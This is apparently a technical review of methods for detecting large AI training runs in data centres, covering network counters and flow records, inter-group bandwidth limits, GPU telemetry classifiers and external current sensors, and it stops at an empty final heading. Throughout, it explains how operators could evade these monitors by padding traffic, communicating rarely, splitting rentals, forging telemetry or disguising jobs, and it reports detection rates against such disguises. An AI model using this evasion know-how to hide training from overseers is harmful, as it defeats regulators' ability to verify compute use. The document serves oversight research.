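Liu and colleagues used only the amount of data passing through each network card, read once a second. Their data came from Alibaba Cloud's service for training in containers (packages that hold a customer's code and everything it needs to run). The service has more than 40,000 GPUs and runs about 2,000 tasks at once. Recording individual connections would have meant changing software inside the customers' containers, which the team ruled out for reasons of privacy, security and stability.

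The bursts were still clear. A typical training step took about 30 seconds, and the cards were almost idle between bursts. The counter averaged each burst over a whole second, so its readings peaked at 15 gigabits per second even though the true peaks were close to the full speed of the link.

The team measured how strongly each frequency was present in each card's readings over time, and grouped the cards whose patterns matched. Cards in the same group served chips that held the same part of the model in different copies. Small delays between the groups' bursts of traffic showed the order of the pipeline, since the first stage sends its burst before the second. With only the counters and the provider's knowledge of which containers belonged to which task, the team got a good idea of how the customer had divided the model. The Huawei system had to work out from the flows which containers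 belonged together.

Liu and colleagues report that 98.2% of the system's alarms for network faults were real (precision) and that it caught 99.3% of those faults (recall). They too assumed that the jobs were training.

Neither system has a known detection rate or false-alarm rate for training, and the researchers had no reason to measure one. The systems rely on a steady rhythm and a fixed set of partners, which would probably distinguish a conventional pre-training run from many independent copies of a model serving users. A provider would first have to exclude small jobs, because Alibaba Cloud's service alone handled about five million training tasks in three years, and more than half of its containers lasted less than an hour.

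A customer could also change the traffic pattern. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta gave up a standard method of congestion control and let the software library that performs the exchanges manage congestion instead. Customers usually control this library on rented machines. Heim and colleagues think disguising traffic is possible but could make the job substantially less efficient. Some disguises may reduce efficiency less than others. If the links carry gradients only 4% of the time, a customer has plenty of room to send meaningless data in the gaps. This would hide the bursts from a byte counter, but it would use some chip time and add some network congestion.

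### A speed limit between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use the difference in size between gradients and text to prevent training rather than detect it. They propose connecting chips in groups of about 128, with full-speed links inside each group and very slow links to chips outside it. Each group would be large enough to run a big model efficiently, but the slow links would keep many groups from training one together. An inspector could check the cables and switches without seeing any code or data.

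They start from Llama's 405 billion parameters and the simplest arrangement, in which every group sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average back. They estimate that each group transfers 812 GB in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. (At two bytes per gradient, the exact figure is 810 GB, which still rounds to 131 GB per second.) For inference, they scale up Meta's published speed for reading prompts from 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs to 40,000 on 128. At 17 bits per token, a group needs 85 KB per second, and training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

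Scher and Thiergart also account for training methods that communicate less. If the groups exchanged a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, training would need only 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB per second, in each direction. This is just above what inference needs, but only about a hundredth of what even this kind of training needs. Ordinary data-parallel training would be impractical, because one exchange of gradients would take about 75 days.

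Loading the model would also take 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that restores full speed for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could try to exchange gradients during these periods, but at 6.2 seconds per step, the groups would train separately for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges.

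They also consider a developer who splits one very deep model into 128 pipeline stages, one per group. The groups would then pass along intermediate results instead of gradients. For a model whose layers pass on 5,000 numbers per token, the limit allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even if the data were compressed a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

The gap is narrower in practice than 1.5 million, because that figure is based on 17 bits per token, which excludes packaging. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that when a service streams its answer to a user, each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply that a group generates about 8,000 tokens per second, or 1.6 MB per second with packaging, which is nearly 13 times the proposed limit.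 An operator could add the packaging outside the group, but would have to redesign its service to do so. Images and video would also exceed the limit, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to accommodate them.

The limit is meant for treaties between states, with inspectors, cameras and perhaps metal enclosures to block hidden radios. A cloud provider could apply a simpler version by renting out groups of chips with only slow links between them. It could then tell a regulator, without watching what the customer does, that those chips are badly suited to large training runs.

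### Serving one model from many servers

Scher and Thiergart's calculation assumes that each copy of a model fits inside a group, so that only text needs to cross the group's boundary. Large mixture-of-experts models may not satisfy this assumption. In early 2025, DeepSeek described a serving system that spreads the experts of one copy over 18 servers while it generates text. Those servers hold 144 chips, more than the 128 in a group.

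The traffic among those servers is heavy. According to DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, each layer sends a token's roughly 7,000 numbers to nine experts at one byte per number, and the results come back at two bytes per number. That is about 190 KB per layer, or 11.5 MB over the model's 61 layers. Generating 1,000 tokens, which take up 2 KB as text, could move up to 11.5 GB between chips, though some of that stays inside a server. By comparison, each chip in the Llama example sent about 13 GB per update.

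Training and inference can also have similar average data rates. A server with eight chips in the Llama example sends an average of about 16 GB per second over a whole training step. A server that generates 1,500 tokens per second with DeepSeek's layout could send about as much. Total traffic is therefore poor evidence of training, and so is the fact alone that many servers are exchanging data.

Timing should still help distinguish training from serving. A serving system exchanges small amounts of data many times per token, while training sends gradients in large bursts at the end of each step. It is unclear whether a provider could rely on this difference, because training a mixture-of-experts model also involves exchanges between experts at every layer, and neither the Huawei nor the Alibaba system was tested on a serving fleet of this kind. A fair test would need flow records from training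 and serving on similar clusters.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines generating answers with training on them. Developers often run generation and training on separate sets of chips, and after an update the new weights must be sent from the training chips to the generation chips.

Suppose a developer trains the 405-billion-parameter model this way and uses 10 million generated tokens for each update. Each update then sends about 21 MB of tokens to the training chips and 810 GB of new weights back to every copy of the model that generates answers. The training chips exchange gradients in bursts, as in pre-training. The chips that generate answers look like a service answering questions, except that they repeatedly receive a complete set of weights.

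An ordinary serving fleet also loads new weights, but only when its operator releases a new version or starts more copies. Repeated transfers of the same size, every few minutes or hours, would be a useful sign of reinforcement learning. To notice them, a provider would need to keep flow records for longer than a minute.

The chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model can be far apart. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using machines in many places that generated answers and received new weights over the internet. If a developer rents the generating chips from one provider and the training chips from another, the first provider sees something close to inference and the second sees a training job much smaller than the whole.

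Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if most training computation went into generating data, their bandwidth limit would not slow that part down. It would still delay new weights from reaching the chips that generate the data. With full-speed links only once every 48 hours, those chips would use weights up to two days old, which would probably slow learning but might not stop it.

### Training that communicates rarely

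In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without combining gradients with the other groups. The groups then combine the changes in their weights and continue training from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would by combining gradients at every step. They can also compress the data they send.

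The evidence that Scher and Thiergart gathered in 2024 came from small models. A 150-million-parameter model that exchanged data every 500 steps did about as well as one trained in the usual way. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when it exchanged data every 125 steps, and worse again when it did so every 500. A separate method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart multiplied the two savings to estimate that a 10,000-fold reduction in data transfer was possible, and acknowledged that the estimate was rough.

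Later work has made the idea more credible without reaching that figure. *DES-LOC* (2025) reports 170 times less communication than ordinary data-parallel training for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model finished in late 2024, on machines on three continents and reports about 400 times less communication. Llama 3.1 405B is about 40 times larger than INTELLECT-1, and the methods may lose quality or efficiency at that size. But regulators planning for the next few years should expect reductions in communication of a few hundredfold to be available.

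Such methods would make the Huawei system's grouping fail. In the Llama example, exchanging data every 100 steps would mean an exchange about every ten minutes. A one-minute record would usually miss it, so the system would list one job as several. Within a single provider, longer records would easily fix this, because an hour of them would contain about six exchanges of up to 810 GB per copy, which would be hard to overlook.

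Training across several sites is harder to detect. If the data were also compressed a hundredfold, each group of 128 chips would send an average of 13.1 MB per second to the outside world. That is 154 times what inference needs to send tokens alone, but only about eight times the 1.6 MB per second of a service that streams text with its packaging. A site that generates video could easily send more. Seferis and Fist expected even a thousandth of the usual gradient traffic to stand out, but a ten-thousandth might not if it were mixed with the traffic of a genuine service.

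These methods mainly hide the size of the run. A site with thousands of chips would normally hold several copies of the model, and those copies would still exchange gradients at every step over the fast local network. The provider at each site could recognise training there but would have trouble showing that the customer's job was part of a larger run.

### From link speed to content

The speed of the links as installed is the easiest thing to report, since the provider chose and bought them. A regulator can use it to judge whether a large training run is practical, and it reveals very little about the customer's business. The 2023 US executive order on AI included network speed in its definition of a reportable cluster. But a rule needs to define the speed carefully. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, reports that links at the top of Meta's network had only a seventh of the capacity that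 the chips below could have used together, and that Meta's software worked around the bottleneck during training. A rule that covered only clusters with full-speed links between all chips would have missed this cluster.

Byte counters record how much data passes through a network card or switch port. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and learned that providers often already collect this kind of data to keep their services running. Daily totals reveal little beyond how busy a customer is. Readings taken every second can reveal how long a training step takes and how the customer has divided the model, as Alibaba Cloud's experience shows. EU rules ask data centres to report the sort of total recorded by counters on the building's outside links, but those counters miss all traffic between accelerators.

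Flow records reveal more about a job, and therefore more about the customer's business. Customers on the Huawei platform kept the layout of their jobs private, and Jiang and colleagues could not obtain it even to test their system on outside customers' jobs. Yet the system is designed to recover that layout. The records can also reveal the size of the model. If 128 chips share a copy of the model and each sends 12.7 GB per update in a ring all-reduce, together they send about 1,620 GB. Each gradient takes two bytes and goes around the ring twice, so dividing by four gives about 405 billion parameters. Compression or a different layout would make the estimate less accurate, but it would still be useful to a competitor.

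| Measuring point | What it shows about the job | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed as installed | Whether a large training run is practical | The type of cluster it rented |
| Byte counters | Volume, and rhythm if read often enough | Activity over time, possibly the layout of the model |
| Flow records | Which chips work together, step length, type of exchange | Number and size of jobs, layout, approximate model size |
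| Taps between chips | The data the chips exchange | Weights, gradients and intermediate results |
| Gateway on outside links | Whether what leaves the site matches declared work | Little while the inspector holds only fingerprints, much more during a check |

A tap copies the data itself as it passes between chips. This could in principle settle whether a job is training, because the copy of a training job's data would include gradients and updated weights. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem to show, from everything the accelerators sent one another, that the cluster ran only the work its operator declared. Engineers also still have to build suitable taps or find existing ones. Since a tap would capture a developer's most valuable secrets, it is hard to justify as routine reporting for commercial customers.

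Cankaya and colleagues propose a less intrusive device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show, in a separate secure facility, that its declared work accounts for that data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The device also rewrites packet headers and evens out timing, because an operator might otherwise hide messages in them.

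So far the design is a specification, which the team thinks a few engineers could turn into a demonstration device within months. It is meant to make it impractical to get the results of a hidden training run out of the building, whether as a file of weights or as answers from an undeclared model, but it would not stop the run itself. The main difficulty for a cloud provider is storage, because someone must keep all the original data for as long as checks are possible. On a service used by the public, that data includes users' conversations.

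## Experiments with readings from the chips themselves

A modern GPU measures its own power draw, temperature and memory use, and software on the server can read these values while a job runs. Researchers can run known jobs, record the readings, and test whether a program can identify each job from the readings alone. Such experiments can produce a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for training, which the network studies lacked.

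### Early work on supercomputer jobs

Research computing centres collected this kind of data before anyone proposed using it to enforce AI rules. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published logs from an MIT cluster that included 224 servers with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. The logs covered more than a million jobs, with GPU readings every tenth of a second. They mostly hoped that others would use the logs to predict failures, schedule jobs better and save power, but they also listed detecting policy violations as a use.

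In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned part of the data into a public test. They ran and labelled 3,430 jobs covering 26 types of neural network. The task was to identify the type of network from about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, including power draw, temperature and utilisation. Their best program was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job, but no program exceeded about 83% on readings from the start, possibly because loading data produces similar readings for every network.

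These results are good for a choice among 26 types, but every labelled job was a training job, so the test could not show whether the readings distinguish training from inference. The accuracy may also be somewhat higher than it would be on new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 records, and records from one job may have ended up in both the training data and the test data.

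In a 2024 review of this work, Heim and colleagues found that later programs had reached 95% on the MIT data, and that others had classified supercomputer jobs about as well, in some cases from power draw alone. They doubted that the results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

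### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a test of whether readings from a GPU can show that it is training a model, which is the question a regulator would ask. They used nine readings from NVML, a software library that NVIDIA provides for its GPUs: the share of time the processor and the memory are each busy, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link to the host server.

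NVIDIA's GPUs have offered these nine readings for several generations. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow a job, and they contain none of the customer's code, data or weights. More detailed measurements can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, whose profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

The experiments used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, with up to eight GPUs in one server. They included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise the job.

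Their program cuts the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each. Some are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others describe changes over time, such as how closely the power draw at one moment resembles that of 20 seconds earlier. The program then classifies the window with a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers to classify the window, and the final classification is decided by majority vote.

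To test the program, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was tested once. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so the program was never tested on a run it had been trained on. It was right 98.2% of the time, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. Logistic regression, a simpler method that uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, was right 89.8% of the time.

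The paper presents these figures as its result for undisguised work, but they come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. The figures must therefore include at least 413 disguised runs. For undisguised work alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new runs when the program had learned from all nine GPU models.

If both results are right, the difference between them suggests that the program began to flag innocent jobs only after it had learned to catch disguised training. The disguised runs were all training runs, so adding them did not change the inference and other jobs. Learning to catch disguised training, which is designed to resemble innocent work, could plausibly cause false alarms.

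The false-alarm rate also seems to apply to each 30-second window, so a chip that serves users around the clock could set off about 88 false alarms a day. A provider would have to combine the results from many windows before raising an alarm, and the experiments don't show how well that would work. The errors may cluster in a few unusual jobs, in which case watching for longer wouldn't help much.

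### New chips and new programs

Providers buy new chips every year, so a classifier is more useful if it works on chips that weren't in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by training on eight GPU models and testing on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. For the B200, the paper reports 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in a table.

This success depends on training the classifier on a variety of chips. A classifier trained on only one data-centre chip model was still more than 90% accurate on the others, but one trained only on a consumer model often fell below 50% on data-centre chips, which is no better than guessing. A large provider could easily avoid this problem by training on the several generations of data-centre chips it owns. All nine chip models came from NVIDIA. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own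 sensors, so a classifier built for NVIDIA's readings may not work with them.

Unfamiliar programs may be harder to classify than programs run on an unfamiliar GPU. The missing GPU had probably run many of the same programs as the other eight, so the classifier could recognise them. In another test, Rahman and Tajdari left out one undisguised program at a time, and average accuracy was still very good, at 97.6%. This test is probably closer to what a provider would face, since customers constantly write new programs.

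### Results on disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. A classifier trained only on honest jobs detected between 0% and 100% of the disguised training runs, depending on the family. After it was trained on examples of a family, it detected all of that family's training runs.

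The more important test is whether the classifier can detect training under a disguise it has not seen. To find out, the researchers left out one family of disguises at a time and trained the classifier on the rest.

| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Families the classifier had seen | 100% |
| Unseen families, excluding those built with knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
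| All 20 unseen families | 92.2% on average |
| Unseen families built with knowledge of the classifier | 43% to 87% |
| Unseen families using several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |

Someone hiding a training run would choose the disguise that worked best, so the lowest detection rates matter more than the averages. Among the families built without knowledge of the classifier, the lowest detection rate was 59%, and five of the 20 families fell below 90%.

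Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader who knows how the classifier works as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a government agency. That is reasonable for a cloud provider, which can keep its classifier secret, but less reasonable for an agreement between rival states. Each side would probably insist on examining the software used to check its computers, so the 43% to 87% range would normally apply.

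The results for several GPUs matter most for large training runs, which never fit on one chip. These results are excellent, but they cover only four families, none built with knowledge of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that hiding a frontier run would not be worth the cost. They may be right, but they don't report how much the disguises slowed training, and a government with a strong motive might accept a cost that a company would not.

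### Power, memory or transfer

Of the nine readings, Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy, which they expect to become more important as evaders learn to hide other signs. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as running inference on them, and therefore about three times as much energy.

Energy use alone does not show that a chip is training, because the monitor doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. An inference job that handles three times as many tokens as a training job uses about as much energy. Energy use does still limit how much training someone can hide in a given amount of electricity.

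Another test by the same researchers supports this objection. They examined 286 ways of running non-training jobs on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the range for training, and language models processing prompts at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. A single measure of chip activity therefore cannot separate training from other jobs, and the classifier needs data on how the readings change over time.

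The version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for actual use reflects this. It first uses all the numbers to determine whether a job is AI. It then uses the shape and rhythm of the readings to separate training from inference, leaving out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed.

One reading a second cannot properly show a cycle shorter than two seconds. Many of the small models in these experiments probably completed several training steps a second, so the classifier must have relied partly on slower changes. One of its 166 numbers is meant to detect the rhythm of epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. Training a small model may involve many passes in a few minutes, while a frontier model is usually trained on most of its data only once or a few times over weeks. However, steps in large runs can last several seconds, long enough to show up at this sampling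 rate. Providers could also take readings more often, since *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's power readings update about ten times a second.

Memory clearly contributed too. During the five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari added measures that compare power with memory use and others that track how memory fills during the first 30 seconds of a job. The measures of how memory fills are useful only if monitoring covers the start of the job.

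Rahman and Tajdari say that the classifier recognised traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, and they credit this for its success with several GPUs. But PCIe traffic is the only data transfer among their nine readings, and they list NVLink traffic as a signal that a future monitor could add. The classifier may have detected NVLink traffic indirectly, for example from dips in power while the chips waited for data. The 99.6% result is therefore not evidence that measuring traffic between accelerators helps to detect training.

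Ranking the readings by usefulness would settle some of this. The paper mentions such a ranking, but the figure it cites shows detection rates for the families of disguise instead, and the paper reports no test that leaves out individual readings. Tang and colleagues did rank their measures for the 26 types of network, and two of the top three were variation in utilisation and variation in power draw. Power is therefore a strong candidate to replace the other readings, but nobody has shown that it could.

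### Estimating FLOP from power

The same readings may also help to estimate how much computation a job performed. In 2026 a researcher tested this on a workstation with two V100s connected by NVLink. The estimate used three signals: the power draw of both chips, the share of time their memory was active, and the data they exchanged over NVLink. The formula removes the energy that went to other things and converts the rest into operations:

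computation = (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for NVLink traffic − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher trained small language models in 88 configurations, ten times each, and calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. He or she then fitted the formula's constants on two thirds of the configurations and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%.

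Removing memory and NVLink traffic from the formula reduced the error to 12.9%. The two signals probably rose and fell with computation, so they added noise and little new information. A small neural network that combined all three signals more flexibly reduced the error to 10.4%.

An error of 10% to 15% would be a big improvement on a chip count, because utilisation can vary about fivefold between jobs with the same bill. A power reading could narrow that range considerably without requiring taps on the connections between chips.

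The test conditions were favourable, though. All the runs were training runs with 16-bit numbers, and the researcher kept only those in which both chips were busy at least 80% of the time. The energy per operation would differ for another chip or number format, so a provider would need to measure it again for each. It would also differ for inference, which uses a larger share of its energy to read memory, so someone would have to establish that a job was training before trusting the estimate.

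*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that NVIDIA's power readings can be off by about 5% in either direction, and that the error differs from chip to chip. Most of the error should average out over thousands of chips.

The same researcher then tried to make the estimates too low. The strongest approach raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% below the true number. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on runs without such interference, but also the easiest to fool. Since one person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it, a determined opponent with more time could probably cause larger errors.

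### Who controls the readings

All of these experiments assume the readings are genuine. The readings are accurate enough when users are honest. Rahman and Tajdari compared them with those from a plug-in meter on a desktop computer and found that, in undisguised jobs, power drawn at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported.

A reading passes through several layers of software before a monitor receives it. The chip's internal software passes it to a driver on the server, which passes it to NVML, which passes it to whatever program requested it. Someone who controls the server can change the number before it arrives, or replay readings recorded during an innocent job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a person can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no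 built-in log that would reveal tampering.

How serious this is depends on who is being watched. A cloud tenant rents accelerators and normally controls only their own programs. The provider runs the software underneath and can read the chips directly, so to hide training, the tenant has to disguise the job itself. The results on disguised training apply to this case.

Some rentals give the tenant more control. If a virtual machine has direct use of a GPU, the driver often runs inside that machine. Cloud operators cannot observe what happens inside a customer's virtual machine, so the system described in *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) uses only readings visible from outside it. The system diagnosed slow AI jobs while adding less than 2% overhead. The researchers did not try to detect training, but their work suggests that a provider still has useful information.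 On a bare-metal server, the provider may have to rely on the server's separate management processor, which often supplies power and temperature but not all nine of the readings.

An operator that owns its hardware can falsify every reading, whether it is a developer with its own data centres or a provider that a government does not trust. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method fails against such an operator without three protections. The monitor has to read the chip in a way that the operator cannot alter, the chip has to sign each reading so that nobody can replace or replay it, and the monitoring software has to prove that it is the approved version.

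NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects a customer's data from the owner of the server. Monfared and colleagues think it is an inadequate starting point against a well-funded opponent, because researchers have already broken it at low cost and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what it promises to prevent.

Monfared and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on the chip's own readings. An inspector sends the GPU a new mathematical puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and measures how long the correct answer takes. A chip busy with other work answers more slowly. Repeating this at random times would give the inspector a rough idea of how heavily the chip is used. However, the puzzles take power and computing time away from paying work and can't distinguish training from inference. The researchers describe the results as rough indicators, not proof.

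*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead uses a probe attached outside the chip, on the grounds that the chip's own readings are reliable only when the operator is honest.

The readings are therefore much more useful when a cloud provider checks an outside customer than when it reports on its own AI developers.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

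The largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments was a single server with eight GPUs. A cluster of 30,000 accelerators has 3,750 such servers, and Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 27,500. The 1,404 runs lasted less than three minutes on average and took about 117 GPU-hours in total, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s.

Large runs are probably easier to detect in some ways. A provider could compare readings from many servers and check whether they rise and fall together, as they would when chips work in lockstep, while a single server shows only a small part of this pattern. Data exchanges also take longer between servers than within one, which may produce clearer dips in power.

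The inference data is more worrying. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that it lacks services with many simultaneous users, which are the jobs a large provider would most need to distinguish from training. A model spread over 18 servers with a constant stream of requests may produce very different readings from a model answering test prompts on one server. If the multi-server readings look more like training, the true false-alarm rate could be far higher than 3.06%.

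The training data has a similar gap. Its undisguised training runs are supervised training and fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't mention reinforcement learning. If a classifier uses 30 seconds of readings at a time, those readings may cover only the part of a reinforcement learning job that resembles inference.

Rahman and Tajdari recommend testing on larger clusters, but the main obstacle is getting suitable data. Frontier developers have the clusters but little reason to publish labelled readings from them. Public computing centres that train open models could do so more easily. For example, Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA accelerators, and researchers used it to develop Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are already public. Readings from such a training run, together with readings from a real inference service on similar chips, would be a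 much better test of whether the 98.2% result holds at the scale where the rules apply.

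## Experiments with external current sensors

An operator who controls a server can falsify the chips' own readings, but a sensor clamped around a chip's power cable sends its signal directly to the sensor's owner. Two experiments from late 2026 used such a sensor to look for training. Both measured an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre accelerator from the same family as the H100.

### What the clamp measures

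Both experiments measure current with a Rogowski coil, a thin flexible loop that closes around the cable without touching the conductor. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field around it, and when the current changes, the changing field produces a small voltage in the coil. An amplifier converts this voltage into a signal proportional to the current.

A steady current produces no voltage in the probe, so the probe registers only changes in current, at frequencies between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. It cannot measure a chip's average power draw, so it cannot be used to estimate FLOP from energy. The one-second rhythm of a training job is also too slow for the probe to record directly, but it still appears in the signal because the current constantly fluctuates rapidly, and the strength of these fluctuations differs between the phases of a training step.

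Software can change the current in the cable only by changing what the chip does. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding page for a follow-up to Rahman and Tajdari's study, cites the risk of falsified readings as the reason for adding external sensors.

### 930 recordings of one accelerator

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp (September 2026) recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings per second. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they recorded ten traces of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 traces covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and leaving the chip idle.

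Their program reduces each trace to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. None depends on the absolute size of the current. One random forest then classifies the work as AI or non-AI, and a second classifies AI work as training or inference. On models not included in its training data, the program's accuracy was 97% and its macro F1 score was 0.955.

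The F1 score combines precision (the share of recordings given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of recordings deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Of the 930 recordings, 510 were training. A program that labeled every recording as training would be right 55% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.24, because its F1 would be 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes.

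The score of 0.955 is therefore very good. But both figures also include confusion between inference and non-AI work, so neither is a false-alarm rate.

### The weight update

Training stands out most during the weight update, a phase that inference lacks. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units are busy and the current is fairly even. The update then reads every weight and its gradient from memory, along with the optimizer's running averages, and does very little arithmetic on them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this phase. The current drops briefly, and a larger share of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies.

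A slower probe than the one in the experiment could also detect this signal. Almost all of it was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the program was still right 94.6% of the time on recordings reduced to about 38,000 readings per second.

Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but recordings of a large run might not. If a step takes 6.2 seconds, as in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, about a fifth of five-second recordings would miss the update. Longer recordings would easily solve this. A harder problem is that each chip in a large cluster may update only a small share of the weights, which would shorten the dip.

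The inference recordings were also narrow. The chip only processed prompts, in batches of the same size as in training, and never generated an answer. This made inference harder to tell from training in one respect, since processing a prompt is nearly the same computation as a forward pass in training. But the test left out generation, which takes most of the time when a chatbot writes a long answer.

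### Detection rates for disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. The table gives 95% intervals across the 17 models. In the last column, the program had learned from the other three disguises but not from the one it was tested on.

| Type of training | Detection rate, trained on ordinary recordings only | Detection rate, also trained on other disguises |
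|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| The three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The hardest disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra rule checks for the short dip during a weight update. It works well, but Gargiulo and Kulp devised it for the disguise that had defeated their program, so the 98% result is weak evidence that it would work against a new disguise. They also calibrated the rule to add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings kept out of the calibration.

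Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which used the chip's own readings, detected only 43% of training under the hardest disguise tested. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes such disguises considerably harder to achieve. This is plausible, but the disguise that produced the 43% figure was designed with knowledge of the classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe the four disguises they tested as a limited set.

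The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer using them would need between 1.4 and more than three times as many chip-hours, which would show up in the provider's bills. If the same losses applied to a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, it would need between 97 million and 228 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. Accelerator counts and current sensors therefore complement each other, because fooling the sensor increases the count.

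### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including when an operator disguises it. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work between rival states, because an operator might evade the classifier by making training perhaps 20% slower. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so the inspectors can confirm that a chip is doing permitted work while recording its signature. After that, the inspectors need only the sensor. An operator hiding training must then imitate the recorded signature of one particular job, which is much harder than making training look like something else.

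Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November, tested this idea on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It cuts the signal into five-second windows, with a new one starting every second, and describes each window with 25 numbers.
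2. It gives each window a score with an isolation forest, a set of 500 trees that split the recordings of permitted work at random. A window unlike those recordings ends up alone after few splits and gets a high score.
3. It compares the score with a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold with separate recordings of permitted work, so that 5% of their windows exceeded it.
4. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

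For the main test, Kimpson recorded a day that included 192 episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four short. The monitor caught all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds between the first training step and the alarm. That median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active.

Kimpson also tried other disguises, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every group, even though it had been given no examples of training. But he did not adapt the disguises to the monitor or include the one that had been hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp to detect.

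The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated tokens for only 28 minutes and read no prompts that day. The alarm came while the chip was idle, and 28 minutes is too short to show that alarms are rare on a busy chip. Kimpson's 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate during token generation is 6.3 an hour.

### An honest and complete reference

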